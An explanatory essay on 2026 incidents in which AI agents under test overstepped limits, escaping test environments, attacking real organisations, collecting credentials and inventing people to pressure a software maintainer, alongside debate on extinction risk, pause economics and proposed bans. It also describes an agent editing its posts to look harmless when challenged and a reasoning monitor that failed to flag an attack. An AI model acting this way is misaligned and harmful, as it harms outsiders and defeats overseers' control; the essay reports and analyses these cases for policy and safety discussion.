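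Anthropic at first called these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the model. It revised this view in September, after finding a fourth case from January and studying the first three more closely. It now also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the record to make it clearer that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

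Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also reports that Anthropic asked outside testers to seal their environments by default, check that every task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact.

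In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta said its testing partner, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Irregular, had misconfigured the test (Reuters, 2026). US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the incident also raised questions about Meta's containment, monitoring and rules for relaxing safeguards during tests.

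The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different kind of incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing escaped. The staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

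AISI attributed the misbehaviour to the agents' persistence on a difficult task, with open internet access and no monitoring designed for the test. It had not told them to leave real people alone because it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable.

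### With perfect operators

If the operators had made no mistakes, probably none of the successful break-ins would have happened. Irregular would have closed the connections in Anthropic's and Meta's tests. OpenAI could not have known about every flaw in its test environment, since its agents found some that nobody had discovered before. But it could have switched on its existing monitors, and its later tests suggest the current version of those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. AISI could have watched its agents as they worked, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

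The models' readiness to attack outsiders is harder to blame on the operators. In September, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarised three similar cases at Google. But Google says its model ended each intrusion after determining that it had reached a real company. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but says that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

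Whether this readiness is an inherent danger depends on whether developers already knew how to train it away. Anthropic has evidence that some of it comes from avoidable defects. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

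Anthropic was already trying to remove such defects. In April, months before it discovered the incidents, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Some bad ones still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings. Better reviewers would have helped, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. It seems that even a careful developer in 2026 did not know how to prevent at least part of the behaviour.

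OpenAI's incident is weaker evidence on this point. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned in July, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, that OpenAI might not have given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails. This objection does not apply to the three cases Anthropic reported in July, because those models had been through Anthropic's safety training.

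### A warning or a repair job

The Future of Life Institute described OpenAI's incident in the title *The most urgent warning shot yet*. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", but meant a warning about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives reasons to expect worse incidents. Alexander accepts several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some protections. But he says safety researchers had always used "misalignment" to mean an AI doing what it was told by means nobody wanted. Because early language models mostly imitated human writing, many people concluded that the old worry about single-minded machines was out of date. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, argued that the worry would return once companies trained models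 to complete long tasks, because that training rewards success. Alexander thinks the incident fits this account perfectly.

These failures also fit some of MIRI's argument. The agents kept pursuing an aim when they met obstacles, and training had given them habits their developers did not want. Some of OpenAI's agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as MIRI expects systems with almost any goal to seek resources. But none of this shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. AISI's worst case is less reassuring, because the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it.

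Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the cases involved different failures but all lacked monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, worries more about the models. He points out that companies have billions of dollars at stake in getting rid of this behaviour, yet several still have models that show it. Even he says that the science is too immature to show that the behaviour is inevitable.

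There is good evidence that fixes help. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's simulation of a badly configured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a follow-up study of AISI's incident, reported by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs replayed from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

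"Found and fixed" is still too strong. A rate of 30% is high for an act that should never happen. OpenAI had already wiped the agents' messages and rebuilt the affected system in early July, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

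The limited damage is not much comfort either. Alexander, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, compares people who are reassured by it to a patient who is diagnosed with early cancer and takes heart because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison works if people already have good reason to think that the danger grows. They do for hacking, because models have become much better at it, but whether they do for extinction is the point in dispute.

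It is also unclear how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, but in most of the others Claude may never have reached the internet. In AISI's test, where internet access was open, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. Neither figure measures how the model would behave in ordinary use, with its filters on and nobody asking it to hack.

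### The charge that the case for doom cannot be tested

In November 2025, before any of these incidents became public, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu raised a more general objection. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argued that Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no evidence for the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They ask for predictions about existing models, not an example of a hostile superintelligence. A theory about how training shapes motives should yield such predictions, they say, and one that applies only to future superintelligence cannot be tested until it is too late to matter.

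Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their online supplement, which lists cases of models resorting to blackmail in experiments, cheating on coding tasks or flattering users. They say one would expect such behavior if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human. They also call such cases rare, noting that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and hardly anyone catches it planning to kill people.

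Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify any suspicion. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

They also reject the comparison with evolution, because natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. The analogy with animal breeding leaves out this difference. Training is more like a person learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

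Their last argument is about the first critical try. They see a long continuum between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not conquer anyone. They argue that AIs will pass through this range and that developers will see problems there and correct them. They also say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

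The incidents of 2026 support both sides of this exchange. As Barnett and colleagues would expect, models got past controls but could not take over, and the companies noticed and made changes. Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task, among the most plausible future risks. However, the attacks fit less well with their view that models' faults are mostly rare and steadily shrinking. The charge that nobody on the other side makes predictions also looks too broad after *AI 2027*, though its prediction about the effects of training was general and did not require anyone to die.

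### Success with weak systems

Readers replied to Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that the worst behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, or may be trivially easy to counter before then, so its absence today shows little. The same reader complained that when experiments do produce such behaviour, people dismiss them as artificial. Another thought the dispute over alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human could also be disastrous just by wanting different things from everyone else.

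The first reply is that good behaviour by weak systems is little evidence about strong ones. The same doubt seems to apply to bad behaviour, which would limit how far advocates of a halt can rely on the incidents. It applies somewhat less strongly, though, because a dangerous system has a reason to behave well during a test, while a safe one has no reason to behave badly.

For example, suppose that 99% of safe systems would pass a certain test, and that 95% of dangerous ones would pass by hiding their aims. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 99/95, or only about 1.04. A failure multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by five, because 5% of dangerous systems would fail, compared with 1% of safe ones. If dangerous systems were bad at hiding their aims and only 20% would pass, a pass would multiply the odds of safety by 99/20, or nearly five.

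The better today's models can hide their intentions, the less reassuring their good behaviour is. Many of the agents in OpenAI's incident wrote down their doubts and plans where their developers could later read them, which suggests that they were not hiding much. Mythos 5 is more worrying because, when Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

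This asymmetry is not enough to extend the argument to superintelligence. A failure shows that something is wrong with the tested model, but the testers may be able to correct it, and the correction may or may not last as models improve. Barnett and colleagues expect that such corrections will usually last, while MIRI expects them to fail eventually.

### What would count for each side

Misbehaviour that could not be blamed on operators would help advocates most. For example, a model might attack outsiders even though its developers had cleaned up its training, its task had an honest solution and its instructions prohibited the attack. It would be worse if such behaviour became more common as models grew more capable, or if models behaved well only when they could tell they were being tested. An agent that kept gathering access after finishing its task, or resisted being switched off when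 the task did not require it to, would support MIRI's argument more directly than anything Anthropic found in its own cases.

Critics would have a stronger case if misbehaviour rates kept falling as capabilities rose, especially in situations that developers had not trained for. Anthropic has some evidence of this from a test it kept out of training, where biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models and was lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Its simulated attacks provide less clear evidence, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If the target had been real, they might have stopped, as Google's model did, or convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Successful predictions would help critics even more, for example if a developer correctly said in advance which change to training would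 remove a behaviour in real use.

MIRI could respond to even a long run of such successes by saying that the models were still too weak to win a conflict with people. That might be true, but it would also be true of every system that anyone could safely test. To answer the charge that MIRI's case is unfalsifiable, its defenders would have to say at what level of ability they expect the improvement to stop, and what developers should see shortly before then.

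## From danger to a halt

People who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can still disagree about whether to stop building it. A halt has drawbacks and might not reduce the danger.

### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose success now is worth 100, success after a delay is worth 95, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If a system built now has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and one built later has a chance *q*, then building now is worth (1 − *p*) · 100 on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*) · 95.

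| *p* (build now) | *q* (build later) | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 47.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 90.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 85.5 |

Waiting is much better in the first case, where present methods would almost certainly fail and later ones have an even chance of working. It is barely better in the second. In the third it is worse, because the delay harms people without any benefit.

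In general, waiting is better when *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)/0.95. Someone who thinks the risk is 95% only needs to expect it to fall to just under 94.7%, because people who would probably have died anyway lose little by waiting. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% needs to expect it to fall by nearly half, to about 5.3%. If the risk is already 5% or less, no reduction would justify this delay.

A temporary pause is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the danger. This holds even when the danger is extreme. If *p* and *q* are both 95%, building now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.75. For anyone who thinks that nothing can reduce the danger, the relevant comparison is between building and never building, and the answer depends on how good a world without superintelligence would be. If such a world is worth 50, a permanent ban is better whenever the risk exceeds 50%. If the risk is 10%,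 a ban is better only if that world is worth more than 90.

A pause can reduce the danger without making any design safer. Suppose that one design in ten is lethal, the other nine are perfectly safe, and nobody can tell which kind the developers have. Building now is worth 90 on average. If a pause let researchers find out, they would build a safe design (worth 95) and abandon a lethal one, leaving a world worth 50. The average would then be 90.5, slightly better than building now. This is the strongest argument for a pause based on insufficient knowledge.

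### The argument from a 10% risk

MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90%, but MIRI's case for a halt doesn't depend on that figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, ask what governments should do if the chance is "only" 10%. They chose that figure because many experts give one close to it, though these estimates are personal judgements rather than measurements. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Bengio has said 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

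Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other risks. Nuclear regulators, for example, require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The comparison shows that no regulator would license a power station with such a risk. But regulators can refuse a power station partly because electricity can come from elsewhere, and nobody has another source for everything a superintelligence might provide. The table also shows how much the argument depends on the loss from delay. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If the loss from waiting that long were 9 instead of 5, a 10% risk would have to fall to about 1% to justify it, and if the loss were 10 or more, no reduction would be enough. At a risk of 95%, a delay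 with a loss of 10 would be justified if the risk fell by just over half a percentage point. So an advocate who gives up the claim that doom is nearly certain can still argue for a long halt, but has to show that little would be lost by halting or that the halt would remove most of the danger.

The halt also has to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Either delay would leave little time for *q* to fall, and the developer that built the system might be less careful than those that had stopped.

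### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues go into much more detail, with fifteen articles and commentary on most of them. They expect the United States and China to lead and other countries to join.

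The main limit is on training computation, measured in basic arithmetic operations. Governments would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 took more than ten times that many, according to figures in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit, 10²³, because between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

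To enforce these limits, governments would keep track of AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The owners could still use them to run existing models. Inspectors could use cameras and power meters to check that nobody was doing forbidden training. Alternatively, they could require slow connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the main limit.

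The limit would weaken if research continued. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Governments would therefore also ban or control research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, lets developers spread training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted. To check for secret work, officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

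If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would normally begin with sanctions. If those failed, any member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, provided it publicly stated its reasons and stopped when the threat was gone. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first, and the others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

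An Executive Council would control the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. In an emergency, the head of a separate technical body could change the training limits for up to thirty days, after which the change would need the Council's agreement. The draft has no expiry date, so the halt would continue until both governments decided to relax it. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a council of five permanent and ten elected members, which could change the limits by majority vote. That would give other countries a real say, but also let a majority loosen the limits over the objections of the United States or China.

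### What the drafters distrust

The training limits follow most directly from distrust of operational safeguards. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they limit training because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities beforehand. If a company trained a system first and tested it afterwards, everyone's safety would depend on the tests being right and on the company keeping control of the system if it failed them. They also reject licensing, because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

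Other provisions have different grounds. The research restrictions exist mainly to keep the training limits effective. Governments would need to track chips and inspect sites even if everyone agreed on which safeguards worked, because neither China nor the United States would take the other's word that it had stopped. The threat of force against outsiders comes from the belief that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

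The drafters do trust operational safeguards for weaker systems. They would let developers train models in the middle band under supervision, and the technical body could stop any run that showed worrying behaviour. They would also allow exceptions, sometimes above the main limit, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The whole agreement is itself a system for monitoring chips, buildings and researchers. This is consistent with distrusting safeguards for stronger systems, because governments that try to deceive inspectors are no more intelligent than the inspectors are, and a failed inspection need not be fatal if somebody discovers the cheating in time.

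Scher and colleagues focused their draft on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. They warned that once models could, governments would also have to control how people ran AI, which would be more intrusive and harder to check. The assumption that running models does little to speed up AI research is hard to defend for the models of late 2026.

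### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), is well known for warning about extinction, but he also makes the most developed case against a long halt. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

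A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, or roughly thirteen years of deaths at the current rate of about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would immediately end all death, a halt of more than thirteen years would allow more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely.

Bostrom counts years of life instead. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400, which is how long they would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it, building it gives a longer expected life as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. This result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing.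 If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

He then lets the risk fall over time. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p₀* the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

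or no wait at all if this is negative. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | build at once | build at once | build at once | build at once |
| 1% | build at once | build at once | build at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | build at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
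| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and doesn't need to last long if it is fast. If the initial risk is 10%, the formula gives a wait of at most about 19 months, whatever the rate of progress. MIRI's argument that a 10% risk justifies a halt of decades therefore fails under Bostrom's assumptions.

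The best choice depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, then with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from building at once to waiting 29 years. Better medicine would also strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90% without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. The draft agreement leaves medical AI largely unrestricted, so work on it could continue during a halt.

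### Whose interests count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, the loss from extinction is vastly greater than eight billion lives, and the loss from a few decades of delay is tiny in comparison. Bostrom made a similar argument in earlier work. He presents the 2026 calculation as only one part of a fuller moral view and says that it implies no particular policy.

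Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, does not think this disclaimer is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom chose to publish the calculation that favours haste and postpone the one that might count against it. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

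A reader who commented on the online version argued that if earlier generations had followed this principle, they would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and people would probably have died out long ago. The same reader thought most politicians would be troubled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. Another commenter answered that people show rather little concern for distant generations in how they save, vote and have children, and cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom similarly replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

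Bostrom is probably right about how governments spend money, but this doesn't justify ignoring future people altogether. Someone can care much more about their own parents than about strangers in the year 3000 and still think that ending the human race would be far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Even modest concern for future people would support longer delays than those in the table, because there could be so many of them. The objection from lost lives is still serious. If superintelligence could have saved lives, a halt of several decades would have victims, mostly the old and the sick, who are least able to wait.

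### Pausing at the end

Bostrom favours a pause in many cases, but a late and short one. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system, because they can then study it in a restricted environment, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. After a year or so the easy improvements would run out. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it widely.

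This plan relies on operational safeguards at the point where MIRI trusts them least. Developers would have to hold a system that might be able to kill everyone, and their tests would have to reveal whether it would try to. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 95% of the time. That version leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system would behave well during tests. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce the dangerous system, so developers who intend to stop at the last moment may stop too late.

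The two sides could settle some of this disagreement by experiment. If researchers learned much more about safety from each new generation of models, and containment held in the meantime, the case for Bostrom's late pause would be stronger. The break-ins of 2026 give some reason to doubt that containment would hold, although known precautions would probably have prevented most of them.

### Keeping everyone to it

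A worldwide halt might also fail because some government cheats. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no government would cheat if it understood the danger, because its own leaders would die too. They concede that a reckless state might cheat if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In that case, they want the major powers to make clear that they would use force.

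This concession is a problem for the argument from a 10% risk. A government that puts the risk at 10% may sincerely want the whole world to stop and still be tempted to cheat, because it would see a 90% chance of a decisive advantage. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. So the lower the risk advocates cite to persuade governments to sign, the more the agreement must depend on inspections and threats.

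Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the approval of every member of the Executive Council, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, and on the threat to withdraw or attack. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on gathering their own intelligence anyway, but the agreement would still be weakest against the two countries most able to break it.

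Yudkowsky and Soares point to the relative success of nuclear non-proliferation over eighty years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The world survived those failures, but according to MIRI it would not survive one failure to prevent superintelligence. On the other hand, building a bomb takes far less equipment than training a leading AI system has so far required, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

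Bostrom lists many other ways a halt could go wrong. A national ban might exempt the armed forces, which would push the work into secret military projects. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI would leap forward when it ended. A state strong enough to enforce the halt might also use its powers for repression. The draft deals with the first two reasonably well, at least on paper, since its limits cover governments and its research restrictions cover hardware and algorithms. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of repression by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a fair comparison if someone is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. But MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do that, so by its own reasoning a dictator with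 an obedient superintelligence is not very likely in the near future.

### Ending the halt

The draft agreement contains no test for when development may resume. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Nobody has the job of deciding whether the conditions have been met, and either member of the Council could refuse to accept that they have.

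Bostrom thinks a temporary halt could easily become permanent. Whenever the time came to resume, leaders could decide to wait a little longer, and they would never be in a hurry if they were always healthy and comfortable. A strictly enforced worldwide agreement would make this more likely, because nobody could continue development. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. He admits, however, that the current lead is only a few months.

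Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work goes well. Their proposal includes a review conference every three years and describes a final stage in which the world builds superintelligence safely. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the transition.

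A halt can reasonably have no end date when nobody knows how long the work will take. But if nobody can say what would end the halt, its supporters cannot claim with much confidence that it would bring the benefit of a later, safer superintelligence. They would then have to defend it as a permanent ban by arguing that a world without superintelligence is good enough.

The halt might also end before anyone is ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders came to suspect a secret project abroad, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. In that case *q* would depend on how much safety research people had done during the halt.

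## Bans that can be lifted and permanent bans

Other proposals are clearer than MIRI's draft agreement about how a halt would end. Some have a lifting condition, which must be met before development may resume, while others are permanent. The condition is a good clue to the argument behind a proposal. If the problem is that nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe, the ban should end when somebody does. If the problem is current methods, the ban should end when researchers have better ones. If the problem is that companies would skip good safeguards, the ban should end when a regulator or a treaty can make them comply. A permanent ban makes sense only if no discovery or institution could remove the danger.

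The clue can mislead, though, because campaigners also choose their wording to attract support, and a legislature can repeal a "permanent" ban whenever it has the votes.

### Consensus and consent

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office quoted these words in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres, alongside the 2023 letter's request for a six-month pause (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

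The condition about scientists mainly expresses the claim that we know too little, because even a perfectly safe design would stay illegal until experts agreed it was safe. But people with other views can accept it too. Someone who thinks control is impossible can expect that nobody will ever meet the condition, and someone who thinks good safeguards are five years away can expect a short ban. This may help explain the range of signatories, who include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

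If experts agreed that a safe method exists but expected a hurried company to skip half of it, they could not say that superintelligence "will be done" safely. The condition for lifting the ban therefore covers danger from the circumstances in which superintelligence is built, as well as inherent danger.

Public support is a separate requirement from safety. Suppose everyone, including every expert, agreed that a superintelligence was safe, but most people didn't want it because they expected to lose their jobs or their say in how the world is run. The ban would continue. Defending this requirement takes a premise about consent, like Häggström's, that developers should not impose so large a change on people who reject it. That premise seems reasonable, but it is not a claim about danger, and someone could accept either requirement without the other.

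It is also unclear who would decide whether there was a consensus. If four in five alignment researchers thought a design was safe and the rest expected it to kill everyone, some people would call that a broad consensus, but many would find the risk unacceptable. The experts would also have to agree before anyone built the system, using only evidence from weaker systems. The ban could therefore last a very long time even if somebody had already found a safe design.

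### ControlAI and the case against slowing down

Andrea Miotti's non-profit ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. Miotti wrote *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* in response to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had called for "pacing" AI development. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had just resigned, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about this threat.

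Miotti is right if only the speed changes, because developers who use the same methods but take six years instead of three will build an equally dangerous machine. But supporters of pacing hope to use the extra time to improve the methods. Anyone who claims that slowing down would achieve nothing has to show either that no method could work or that developers would not find one in the extra years.

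Some of the disagreement is about the word "superintelligence". Miotti uses it for swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". By that definition a controlled superintelligence is impossible, because a system people could control would not count as one. The companies use the word for extremely capable AI that they hope to control.

Read literally, Miotti's ban would permit AI that far exceeded humans but stayed under control, so it does not need the claim of impossibility. Hardly anyone wants to build uncontrollable AI, so the dispute is over what developers must show before they build a system. If they must show that it will be controllable, the ban depends on the claim of insufficient knowledge.

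### Alex Sobel's bill

ControlAI also drafted the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. It would also have the government promote an international prohibition and monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that could contribute to building a superintelligence.

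Sobel's definition covers an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition does not compare machines with people, so a program that outdid every living mathematician would remain legal if it had no way of getting past the police or the army. A much narrower system that could disable the government's computer networks might be illegal.

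This definition is closely tied to the danger, and it avoids arguments about how many human skills a machine has to surpass. But before building a system, a developer would need to know what it could do to a government, which may be as hard as knowing whether it will be safe.

The definition also depends on a system's capabilities rather than its inclinations. A perfectly obedient AI would be illegal if it were powerful enough, whereas Miotti's definition would exempt it. Obedient systems are included for good reason, since an owner could order one to subvert the authorities. Better alignment would not remove that danger and might increase it. But then the argument for a ban is partly that nobody could be trusted with such a machine, which is a version of the claim about conditions.

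### The Sanders–Casar Act

Sanders wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced it on 23 September, and the Senate version is S. 5493. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors' press release of that day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the Act "forthcoming legislation".

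Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the summary they released first and their press release of 23 September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to have them. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

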